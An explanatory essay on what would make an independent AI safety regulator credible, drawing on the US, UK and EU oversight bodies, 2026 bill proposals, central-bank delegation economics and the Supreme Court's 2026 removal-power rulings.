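# What makes an independent AI safety regulator credible

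## Who oversees AI safety today, and what independence and credibility mean

An independent regulator is a public body that applies a legal mandate without case-by-case instructions from politicians or the industry it regulates. The legislature writes the mandate and can change it, and courts can strike down the regulator's decisions. Central banks that set interest rates are the best-known examples. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, also began as an independent regulator. The public bodies that do most of the AI safety work in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union are offices inside government departments, so they are not independent in this sense. In 2026 several American politicians and scholars proposed stronger agencies, but few proposed independent ones.

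Credibility is the degree to which firms, the public and other governments expect a regulator to do what it has said it will do, even when that is difficult. Suppose a regulator announces that it will block any AI model that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. Following through becomes difficult when a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) has spent billions of dollars on a model that fails the test, investors are waiting for the release and a foreign competitor is close behind. A developer that expected the block will have worked early to avoid failing, but one that expected a waiver probably won't have. A good part of the regulator's effect therefore comes from what people believe about it, long before it decides anything. Credibility in this sense has little to do with strictness, since a regulator can be credible but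 of little use if it promises very little and does what it promised.

Independence describes how a regulator is set up, while credibility depends on whether people believe it will do what it says. Independence may not be necessary for credibility, since a government with a long record of keeping its word might be credible without delegating decisions to anyone. It is also not sufficient, because no one would believe an independent body that had no staff and no powers.

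### Independent of whom, and on paper or in practice

In the AI debate, "independent" can mean independent from politicians or from industry, and people often don't say which they mean. Independence from politicians depends on insulation, the legal and practical barriers that keep politicians from steering a regulator's individual decisions. Independence from industry is protection against capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. A regulator can have one kind of independence without the other. For example, a commission might have members whom no president can remove but who all hope to work for a frontier developer afterwards. Civil servants who would never take such a job might work under a minister who decides every case personally.

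In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, meaning monitors independent of those companies. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) is concerned with independence from politics and favours an independent agency in principle because it would reduce political pressure.

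Formal (de jure) independence is the independence a regulator has in statute, and actual (de facto) independence is what it has in practice. Either can exceed the other. Officials with strong legal protection may still defer to a president, and an office with no legal protection may operate freely for years because ministers find it useful to leave it alone. Anyone can check formal independence by reading the statute, but actual independence is much harder to observe because the conversations that sway decisions are seldom recorded.

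Central banks became the standard model of an independent body because of the high inflation in many rich countries in the 1970s and early 1980s. Economists partly blamed politicians, who benefit from low interest rates before the resulting inflation arrives. From about 1990, dozens of countries let their central banks set monetary policy without government instruction, which gave researchers an unusually large set of cases to compare.

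### The bodies that exist

The American body began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change fits an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* explains.

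The center's formal place in government has not changed. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* places it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It is meant to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That role is quite different from policing the industry. The focus areas NIST (2026) listed in March start with helping AI spread through the American economy, followed by shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, and then deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. An office with those tasks may test models very well, but it has a stake in the industry's success, which bears on its independence from industry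 whatever happens in politics.

According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), the center got a new director in April, and the government fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The center's officials were later asked to report informally to a White House office.

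This last point comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, it is a clear example of the gap between formal and actual independence, because the center moved closer to the president without any change in its legal position. The center already had little formal independence. The Associated Press calls it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, but in the sense used here it is an ordinary government office. Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or mute findings out of deference to the technology industry. On that view, the center would lose its independence from both politicians and industry, because firms would influence it through the politicians. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more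 prominence, and perhaps more money.

The center is still publishing some material. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring "uplift", roughly the extra ability an AI system gives its user, and has published practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate models. But the missing reports were test results on a named company's model, not guidance on how to test.

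Meanwhile, the White House has been setting up its own oversight, nearly all of it voluntary. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, describes a June executive order that asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. In late September, executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Trump that calls for outside reviews and risk assessments. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

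Days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force, which is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and answers to the president and his chief of staff. El Cronista noted that nothing public by 5 October gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord. But by early December it had given the developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so it is hard to see what legal consequence missing the deadline could have. The government has some binding power over models, but Rep. Lieu's office points out that the Commerce Department had to use an export law when it moved against two of Anthropic's models in June.

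The UK AI Security Institute is better funded than the American center but has a similar legal weakness. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and keeps it inside the science and technology ministry. It tests frontier models, often before release, and publishes its findings. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, based on the Associated Press's estimate that the American center's $10 million is about an eighth of the British figure. It has no statute of its own and no power to demand a model or to stop one. Developers give it access voluntarily. Any freedom it has to publish awkward results depends on custom and the goodwill of ministers, who could withdraw that freedom without asking Parliament.

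The EU AI Office is the oversight body backed by legal enforcement powers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up in 2024 inside its digital policy department. The powers belong to the Commission, and the Office does the work on its behalf. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order developers to reduce serious risks, and restrict or recall models. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

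The EU treaties forbid the Commission to take instructions from national governments, which gives the Office some protection from those governments that a national ministry could not offer. It has no such protection from the commissioners, who also run the EU's trade and industrial policy and would like European AI companies to grow.

| Body | Where it sits | Who can dismiss its head | Who pays | What it can compel |
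|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | In NIST, part of the Commerce Department | The administration, which fired one director within days in April 2026 | Federal budget, $10 million a year | Nothing; testing is voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | In the science and technology ministry | The ministry, under ordinary civil service rules | The ministry's budget, roughly $80 million a year | Nothing; developers give access by agreement |
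| EU AI Office | In the European Commission's digital policy department | The Commission, under EU staff rules | EU budget | Through the Commission: documents, access for evaluation, risk reduction, recall, fines |

None of the three heads has for-cause removal protection, which would allow dismissal only for stated faults such as neglect of duty, and not over policy. A body can still have real powers without that protection, as the EU column on compulsion shows. Another example is the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars, publishes the data and sets binding standards, work that the Associated Press contrasts with AI testing. The agency sits inside the Transportation Department, and the president can dismiss its administrator. Most of the AI bills now in Washington would likewise provide power rather than independence.

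### The proposals for a new agency

Of those proposing a regulator, Sunstein takes independence most seriously and is the most frank about the obstacle. His AI Regulatory Commission would have five members and a chair, because he thinks a group deliberates better than a single head and brings in more points of view. It could investigate, require regular reports from AI companies, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. Courts could review its rules and penalties. He leaves open whether it should license models and whether AI companies should fund it, and he calls the outline tentative.

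Sunstein thinks the Constitution probably doesn't allow Congress to create an independent commission of this kind after the Supreme Court's rulings of June 2026, which spared the Federal Reserve and perhaps little else. As a fallback, he suggests that the president could publicly promise to respect for-cause protection for the members. He admits that nobody could enforce this promise but thinks it could still matter. Perhaps it could, but independent bodies exist to replace promises like this, which a president can easily make and then drop when they become inconvenient.

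Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, called in June 2026 for a body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress created that commission in the 1970s by breaking up an older agency that had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The American AI center has a similar mix of tasks.

The two newest texts date from the first week of December 2026. Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing regime that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the government, would test whether developers meet safety requirements. Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on them too. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does. But submitting models is voluntary under the June order,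 so the bill would at least make it a condition of release. According to MeriTalk, Schiff argues for compulsion on the grounds that profit and competition weaken voluntary safeguards, because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind those that don't.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who is a Republican. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the current bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, even internal deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The center could also make companies set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow, and could require a given level of human oversight. In practice, that would let it ban fully automated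 AI research. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the rest would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the draft's biggest problem.

Another problem for credibility is that both bills, like the FRONTIER Act, place the new regulator in the Commerce Department. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire at any time, would decide whether to block a dangerous model. The draft would also give large new powers to the center that lost two directors in four months. Its sponsors may have concluded that the courts leave them no better option or that speed matters more, and the draft could change. Under the current version, a developer trying to predict whether the government would block its model would have to predict what the president would want at the time.

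Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Authority goes furthest in keeping decisions with politicians. The authority would charter only smaller firms, and any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice in November, and the elections left Democrats holding at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by the count of Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Those majorities fall short of the two-thirds in each chamber that it takes to pass a law over a presidential veto, and Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation.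 The delay leaves time to settle what an agency would need before anyone had reason to believe its promises:

- a reason for politicians to hand the decision over, and to leave it there once it starts to hurt
- office-holders whom nobody can dismiss for an unwelcome decision
- money, expertise and access to models that neither a politician nor a developer can cut off at will
- a mandate clear enough for outsiders to tell whether the agency has kept to it
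- prior agreement on who gains from the policy, who loses and who gets compensation

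## Why governments delegate: the problem of keeping a promise

Politicians seldom give power away, so they need a reason to hand decisions about AI safety to someone they can't instruct. The standard reason in economics is time inconsistency, which means that the policy that is best to announce today is no longer best to carry out once others have acted on the announcement. Firms and households act on what they expect a government to do, and they may not believe the announcements of a government that is free to change its mind later.

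*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose it would be best for society if nobody built there. The government announces that it will never pay for dams and levees, and if people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses are standing, protecting them is the better choice, even for a government that was sincere when it made the announcement. People foresee this, so they build on the plain, and army engineers then build the levees.

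Patents raise the same problem. A government encourages invention by promising inventors a temporary monopoly, but once an invention exists, the efficient choice would be to cancel the patent and let everyone copy it. Few people would recommend this, because it would so obviously discourage later inventors. Kydland and Prescott thought economists were giving equally bad advice about inflation without noticing.

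The government in these examples is competent and honest. Kydland and Prescott assumed that everyone agreed on the goal and that policymakers knew what their actions would do. Even so, a government that chose the best action at each moment did worse than one that followed a rule. They recommended simple rules, so that anyone could see when a policymaker broke them, and procedures that made the rules slow to change. For example, Congress could pass rules for monetary and tax policy that took effect only after two years.

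### Why promises of low inflation fail

Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, turned Kydland and Prescott's inflation example into an explanation of why inflation was so high. In a common version of the story, workers and firms agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and output goes up for a while. Only the surprise matters, so output differs from its natural level by

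b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected and b is the strength of the response. The government would like output to be k above its natural level, because taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment lower than would be good for society. It also dislikes inflation, to which it gives a weight of a. Its loss is

L = ½(b(π − πᵉ) − k)² + ½aπ²

When the government chooses π, people have already formed their expectations, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. It does best where the derivative of the loss is zero:

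b(b(π − πᵉ) − k) + aπ = 0

People know how the government makes this choice and forecast it correctly, so πᵉ = π. The surprise term drops out, which leaves

π = bk/a

Output is then at its natural level, so the government has created inflation and gained nothing from it.

Take a = 1, b = 1 and k = 2. If people expect no inflation, the government's best choice is inflation of 1. If they expect 1, its best choice is 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, it is 1.75. The best choice matches the expectation only at 2. The loss there is 4, half from missing the output target and half from inflation. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would miss the output target by just as much, but its loss would be 2. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) points out that policymakers who care a lot about unemployment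 and little about inflation end up with more inflation and no less unemployment.

A government might still keep its word in order to be believed next time. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out when this motive is strong enough. In the numbers above, a government that promises zero inflation and then creates inflation of 1 cuts its loss from 2 to 1. Suppose people respond by expecting inflation of 2 in the next period, then trust the government again. The loss in that next period is 4 instead of 2. Cheating lowers the loss by 1 now and raises it by 2 later, so the government will keep its promise if it cares about the next period at least half as much as about this one. Barro and Gordon used a slightly different loss, for which the two changes are equal. A government with any impatience would then break a promise of zero inflation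 and could keep only a looser one. Politicians who expect to lose the next election may be very impatient.

*Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) disputes this whole account, arguing that nothing forces a central bank to exploit people's expectations and that officials who understand where doing so leads can choose not to. That is true, and some officials probably do show this restraint. But wage setters can't see officials' intentions, so they have to guess how long the restraint will last and whether the next official will share it.

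### Delegating to someone with different priorities

Delegation is the transfer of a decision from elected politicians to a separate body with its own mandate. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that delegation can help even if the new decision-maker is as free to choose as the government was, as long as they dislike inflation more than society does. In a simple example, if the government appoints a central banker who gives inflation a weight of 4, compared with society's 1, inflation falls from 2 to 0.5. The loss, measured by society's weight, is then 2.125, nearly as good as the 2 that a binding promise would achieve.

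Rogoff concluded that the ideal weight on inflation is large but finite, because a banker who cared only about inflation would do nothing to cushion output against shocks. Suppose a jump in oil prices would cut output by 2. A policymaker with society's priorities would let inflation rise by 1, which would reduce the fall in output to 1. The banker with a weight of 4 would let inflation rise by only 0.4, so output would fall by 1.6. Levine, Stern and Trillas (2003) found in *Independent Utility Regulators* that the larger the shocks, the closer the ideal banker's priorities are to the government's own.

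There is some evidence of this drawback. Debelle and Fischer noted that Germany's Bundesbank, whose record on inflation other countries envied, had presided over two big recessions since 1980 to keep inflation low. They found this puzzling for such a credible bank, because people who believe a promise of low inflation should adjust to it without a recession.

The government also has to know which way its own judgement will err. *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited* (Persson and Tabellini, 2024) explains that central banks whose interest rates had fallen to zero after the financial crisis had the reverse problem of wanting people to expect more inflation. An official chosen for hating inflation would have been badly placed to persuade the public to expect it.

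*Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh, 1995) proposed changing the banker's incentives instead of looking for a banker with unusual priorities. In the example, the government would appoint someone who shares its priorities and charge that person a penalty of 2 for each point of inflation. The penalty exactly offsets the temptation to create surprise inflation, so average inflation is zero. Unlike Rogoff's banker, this banker still responds to an oil shock as society would want.

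No government has signed quite this contract, and Pohoață, Diaconașu and Negru (2023), in *The independence of Central Banks, a reductio ad impossibile*, mock it as one nobody has ever seen. But New Zealand came fairly close. Under a 1989 act, its finance minister and central bank governor publicly agreed on an inflation target of 0 to 2%, and the governor could lose the job for missing it.

A more serious objection to both remedies is that if a government can't commit itself to low inflation, people have little reason to trust it to leave the central banker alone. Levine and colleagues call this the fundamental theoretical problem with Rogoff's solution, because the government could wait until people had formed their expectations and then sack or overrule the banker. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* argues that contracts with a central bank "merely relocate" the motive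 to break promises.

Walsh argues in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995) that changing an institution is usually harder for a government than changing a policy. The government may need to pass a law, perhaps with more than a simple majority, and it has to act in public. This seems right, but it means delegation works only if interfering with the agency is harder than breaking the original promise would have been. It doesn't work if a minister can overrule the agency with a phone call.

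Governments have delegated on a large scale. Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi (2021), in *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation*, report 266 reforms of central bank independence between 1985 and 2012, about three quarters of which strengthened it. However, they did not find strong evidence that independence necessarily lowers inflation.

### An illustration: licensing an AI model

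The same reasoning can apply to AI safety. The numbers in this example are invented to show how the incentives work.

A frontier developer is building a model. Launching it would be worth 10 to society, including 5 of profit for the developer. Without safeguards, the expected harm is 8. Safeguards would cut the expected harm to 1 and cost the developer 3, but the developer has to build them in before it applies for a licence. A launch with safeguards is best for society, since it is worth 10 − 1 − 3 = 6, while a launch without them is worth 10 − 8 = 2. The government therefore announces that it will license only models with safeguards.

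Suppose the developer then applies with a finished model that has no safeguards, and it is too late to add them. If the government blocks the model, society gets nothing, and if it waives the rule, society gets 2. A government that weighs harm at 1, counting a unit of harm the same as a unit of benefit, will waive the rule. The developer can anticipate this. It would earn 5 − 3 = 2 with safeguards and 5 without them, so it doesn't invest in them.

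Suppose the government gives the decision to an independent regulator that weighs harm more heavily. The regulator will block the unsafe model if the weight it puts on harm is above 1.25, because 8 × 1.25 = 10. It will pass the safe model if that weight is below 10. Between those limits, the developer can earn 2 with safeguards and nothing without them, so it pays for the safeguards.

| Decision-maker's weight on harm | Unsafe finished model | Safe finished model | Developer's choice | Value to society |
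|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25, including the government's 1 | Waives the rule | Passes it | Skips safeguards | 2 |
| Between 1.25 and 10 | Blocks it | Passes it | Pays for safeguards | 6 |
| Above 10 | Blocks it | Blocks it | Gives up on launching | 0 |

The last column uses society's own weight of 1. A regulator with a weight above 10 does more damage than the weak government did, because it blocks models that society would want and gives developers no reason to make them safe.

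The range from 1.25 to 10 is wide, so the government doesn't need to find an official with exactly the right attitude to risk. But a weight in the lower part of the range is better when safeguards fail. Suppose a developer pays for safeguards in good faith, but they fail and the expected harm is still 8. If the model is unusually good at finding new medicines and would be worth 30 to society, launching it would bring a net benefit of 22. A regulator with a weight of 5 would count the harm as 40 and block the model, while one with a weight of 2 would count it as 16 and allow it. Rogoff preferred a finite weight on inflation because of the same trade-off.

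Fines could achieve some of this without delegation. A fine of 4 for launching without safeguards would leave the developer with 1, less than the 2 it could earn by launching with them. The government would have less reason to waive the fine than to waive a ban, because collecting a fine transfers money without depriving society of the launch. Developers would still lobby against it, and a fine would not stop a launch that has already become dangerous. Still, the argument for delegating is stronger for decisions that hurt everyone, such as blocking or recalling a model, than for ordinary penalties.

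Reputation might help too. If the government blocks one unsafe model, it gives up 2, but if developers then believe its promise about the next model, society gets 6 from the next model instead of 2. A government has good reason to be firm if it expects a steady stream of applications, but much less if it is considering a single very valuable model a few months before an election.

### The opposite promise

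A developer also needs to believe that the regulator will let it earn a return once it has complied. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses a tax on savings to illustrate this problem. Before people save, a government would promise a moderate tax to avoid discouraging them. Once they have saved, a heavy tax can no longer discourage that saving. In the simplest version, people foresee that the government will take everything, so nobody saves.

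Telephone and electricity companies have good reason to worry that governments will break their promises. Spiller explains in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* (1992) that their equipment has little use outside the industry and that most of their customers are ordinary domestic consumers. A government can please voters by forcing prices down, and the company can't take its cables elsewhere. Investors who expect this to happen stay away or demand a very high return.

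In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, Levy and Spiller (1994) compared telecommunications in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that privatised companies could perform well under many kinds of regulation, as long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. The restraint did not have to be an independent agency. Jamaica used detailed licences that the government could not change on its own. In Britain, the commitment rested on the courts' tradition of upholding contracts, according to *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994). Argentina sold its telephone network but left the government with enormous discretion, and only three outside investors wanted to take over the companies.

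Spiller doubted that an independent agency with a vague mandate would protect investors much, because it could bankrupt a company even against the government's wishes. In the licensing example, a developer that has already spent 3 on safeguards will still do further work costing 4 if the regulator demands it, because launching earns 5. But the developer loses 2 over the whole project, and it would never have started if it had expected the extra demand. So the regulator has to promise both to block models that fail the standard and to pass models that meet it.

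Frontier developers are probably less exposed than telephone companies. They can sell abroad, move staff and run a model from data centers in another country, although the data centers are hard to move. The remedy is also harder to apply to AI. Spiller thought that in countries with very strong executives, commitment might be possible only through rigid rules that leave regulators little discretion, and he recognised that such rules make it harder to respond to new technologies. A licence that fixed the safety tests for ten years would reassure investors, but the tests would be out of date long before it expired.

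### Temptation or disagreement about the risk

Everyone in the licensing example agrees that the expected harm without safeguards is 8. Suppose instead that the government puts it at 3. A launch is then worth 7 without safeguards and 6 with them, so the government doesn't want the rule. If the government puts the harm at 15, it will block the unsafe model without an independent regulator. It has a time inconsistency problem only if it puts the harm between 4 and 10, which is high enough that it wants safeguards beforehand but low enough that it will still allow the finished model to launch without them.

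The theory of delegation was developed for that middle case. Kydland and Prescott assumed an agreed objective, and Barro and Gordon explicitly left out disagreements over how bad inflation and unemployment are. Levine and colleagues distinguish the credibility problem from two others, which arise when the authority and the private sector know different things, or when the authority serves special interests or its own re-election. AI regulation may well have all three problems. A regulator that gives heavy weight to harm would deal with the credibility problem, but it wouldn't know any more about a developer's model than the government did.

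Uncertainty also makes promises harder to judge. Suppose new tests show that a model is much less dangerous than people feared when the government wrote the rule. Waiving the rule would be sensible, but outsiders could mistake it for giving in to pressure. Levine and colleagues describe the same difficulty with monetary rules, where people struggle to tell a revision based on new information from a broken promise. Independence helps a little because a regulator with no election to win has one less reason to give in, so its explanation is easier to believe.

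The EU fits the theory better than the United States does. The European Commission's power to recall models amounts to a promise to use it when necessary, but the Commission also wants European AI companies to grow, which gives it a reason to go easy on them. In the United States, President Trump and the members of Congress who want binding rules disagree about whether such rules are worth having, which is a different problem from promising to block unsafe models and then backing down.

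Those members might still want an independent agency to bind presidents who take the risk less seriously than they do. That may be a good reason, but it is different from Kydland and Prescott's. A government that delegates to make its own promises believable benefits when people trust the agency, so it has some reason to leave the agency alone. A president who thinks the risk is small gets no such benefit and will see the agency as an obstacle. An agency created to restrain such a president therefore needs stronger legal protection from the start.

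## Appointment, tenure and removal

A law that protects a regulator's leaders must specify how they are appointed, how long they serve and who can dismiss them. In the United States, dismissal now matters most. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court allowed the president to fire the leaders of agencies that enforce the law, whatever protection Congress had given them, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The same day, *Trump v. Cook* (2026) kept a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in her job for the time being.

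### The legal tools and how politicians get around them

Long terms let officials outlast the politicians they have displeased. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, serve seven years, and governors of the Fed serve fourteen. If Congress also staggers the terms, only a few end during any one presidency, so a new president may need years to appoint a majority. In practice, many officials leave early. The head of the FTC customarily resigns after a change of president, and Lisa Cook, the Fed governor in the 2026 case, first joined the board to finish the last two years of someone else's term.

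A commission with several members is harder to take over than an agency with one director, because the president has to win over or replace a majority. Party limits make this harder still. No more than three of the FTC's five members may belong to one party, so a full commission has at least two members from outside that party who can see what the agency is doing and object in public. But the law doesn't guarantee that those seats will be filled. After President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025, only Republicans remained, and by June 2026 the commission had two members.

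Congress can also divide the power of appointment. The president nominates FTC commissioners and Fed governors, and the Senate has to confirm them. The Second Bank of the United States, founded in 1816, divided the power further. The president chose five of its 25 directors, and private shareholders chose the rest. The Fed still has a limited version of this arrangement, since commercial banks own its regional banks, whose representatives help set interest rates. An AI regulator could hardly copy it, because the private parties with the most at stake would be the developers it would regulate. Presidents can also get around the Senate to some extent by promoting a sitting member, as Trump did when he picked a new FTC chair from the existing commissioners on his first day in office.

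For-cause protection prevents a president from dismissing an official over policy, but the president can still look for a fault to use as an excuse, or demote the official instead. *Can the Federal Reserve Be Split in Two?* (Tarullo, 2025) explains that the law protects a governor's seat on the Fed's board but is unclear on whether it protects the leadership posts. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, gave up that post about a year and a half early, amid reports that Trump might try to remove him. He kept his seat on the board and said that a long legal battle would have distracted the Fed.

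A ban on instructions, like the one that protects the European Commission from national governments, stops ministers from ordering a particular decision. It does little for officials who can lose their jobs at any time, since they can usually guess what the minister wants and have a reason to do it.

An agency free from prior review can issue rules without first sending them to the White House. Cabinet departments have needed White House approval for significant rules since the 1980s. President Clinton's 1993 order on White House review exempted independent agencies, and later presidents kept the exemption until Trump ended it in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215. Independent agencies must now send each significant draft rule to the White House budget office with an analysis of costs and benefits. According to Tarullo, an agency can't issue the rule until the office approves it or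 lets a deadline pass, usually 90 days, and it can appeal only to the president. The office may also stop the agency from spending money on particular activities, where the law allows. A president can therefore delay a safety rule without firing anyone, and a developer could release a new model during a 90-day review.

In her dissent in *Slaughter*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that most of these tools depend on for-cause protection. A seven-year term offers little security if the president can end it at any time. Party balance disappears if the president fires every member from the other party, and enough firings could leave a commission with only its chair.

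### Trump v. Slaughter

Under the FTC's founding law of 1914, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump didn't accuse the two Democrats he removed, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, of any of these. He told them that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts because the Supreme Court had ruled against the president in a nearly identical case, *Humphrey's Executor*, in 1935. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired a conservative FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The ruling was unanimous. The justices reasoned that the FTC's work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's, and that it used none of the president's executive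 power. For ninety years, Congress relied on that decision when it created independent agencies.

The Supreme Court has now overruled it by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss the officials who use it. Under his test, an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties. He thought the FTC clearly did so, because it writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them itself and takes them to court for penalties.

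Sotomayor, with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution doesn't mention removal except by impeachment. Before ratification, Alexander Hamilton had assured Americans that a president would need the Senate's consent to displace an officer. Congress began protecting commissioners from removal at will in 1887, and more than a dozen presidents accepted the practice. Sotomayor also denied that this protection puts an agency beyond a president's influence. Presidents choose the FTC's chair, shape its budget and can dismiss commissioners who neglect their work. The agency's priorities have changed noticeably from one administration to the next.

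Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress had given independent agencies wide powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it thought the president wouldn't control them. Now that the president does, a company out of favour with the White House could face one hostile agency after another. Congress may also find these powers hard to take back. It needed only a simple majority to grant them, but a president who wants to keep them can veto any bill that would remove them.

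### The argument for presidential control

Roberts also argues that if one elected person is responsible for everything the executive branch does, voters know whom to blame when it goes wrong and can vote that person out. Hamilton defended a single president on these grounds, arguing that members of a governing committee can hide their mistakes and blame one another. Voters can't remove an FTC commissioner, and if the president can't either, a commissioner who makes bad but lawful decisions can keep making them until the term ends.

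Independence from the president may not take the politics out of an agency. Roberts argued that shielded agencies tend to fall under the influence of Congress instead, and he cited a 2001 article in which Kagan, then a law professor, made a similar point. He also saw no natural limit to such protection. If Congress may protect any official whenever it seems reasonable, he argued, it could put the environmental regulator and most of the Justice Department beyond the control of the president elected to run them.

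This argument is especially strong for AI. Blocking a model may delay new medicines or let a foreign competitor get ahead, and approving it may expose millions of people to a danger they never agreed to. Experts can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority on how much of it a country should accept. The people who will live with the result have a good claim to decide that through someone they can remove. A commission whose members serve fourteen-year terms could be too strict or too lax for years before anyone could correct it.

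This kind of accountability comes late and is very blunt. Voters choose a president on many issues at once, and a president in a second term will never face them again. By the time voters learn that a waiver was a mistake, the harm may be done. They can also have good reasons to want their government bound in advance, as the inflation example showed. Congress, which voters also elect, had bound presidents in this way for well over a century. Roberts's argument shows that an independent AI regulator would weaken democratic accountability, but it is less convincing as a reason to forbid elected politicians from creating one.

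### Trump v. Cook and the exception for the Federal Reserve

In August 2025, Bill Pulte, the head of a federal housing agency, published a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her main residence at the same time. Within half an hour, Trump demanded on social media that she resign, and five days later he announced he was firing her. No president had tried to fire a Fed governor in the bank's 111-year history.

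Cook denies the allegation. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026) quotes her as saying Trump wanted her out because she "refused to bow to political pressure" on interest rates. Her lawyer says an earlier application to the same lender described the second home as a vacation home. A district court ordered that she stay in office during her lawsuit, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order. The justices refused by five votes to four.

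Roberts wrote this opinion as well, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter* joined him. The law lets a president remove a Fed governor "for cause" but doesn't list the causes. The government argued that courts couldn't review the president's view of what counts as cause, that nearly any concern about a governor's conduct or competence was enough, and that no court could keep a governor in office during a lawsuit. Roberts thought accepting any of these arguments would in effect let presidents fire governors at will.

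He also rejected Cook's argument that only ineligibility or poor performance in office could count. Courts should instead consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. The main issue is whether it shows that the governor is unfit, or whether the president just wants someone more agreeable.

The decision rests on procedure. Rulings from 1901 and 1903 had established that officials with a fixed term and protection from dismissal must have notice and a hearing before they lose their jobs. The hearing needn't be a trial and can take place entirely in writing. But Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and a social media post telling her to resign didn't meet that standard.

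Roberts's reasons for reading the law this way resemble the economists' case for credibility. He reasoned that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, governors would have that in mind whenever they voted on interest rates. He added that the Fed needs to be seen as independent as well as to be independent.

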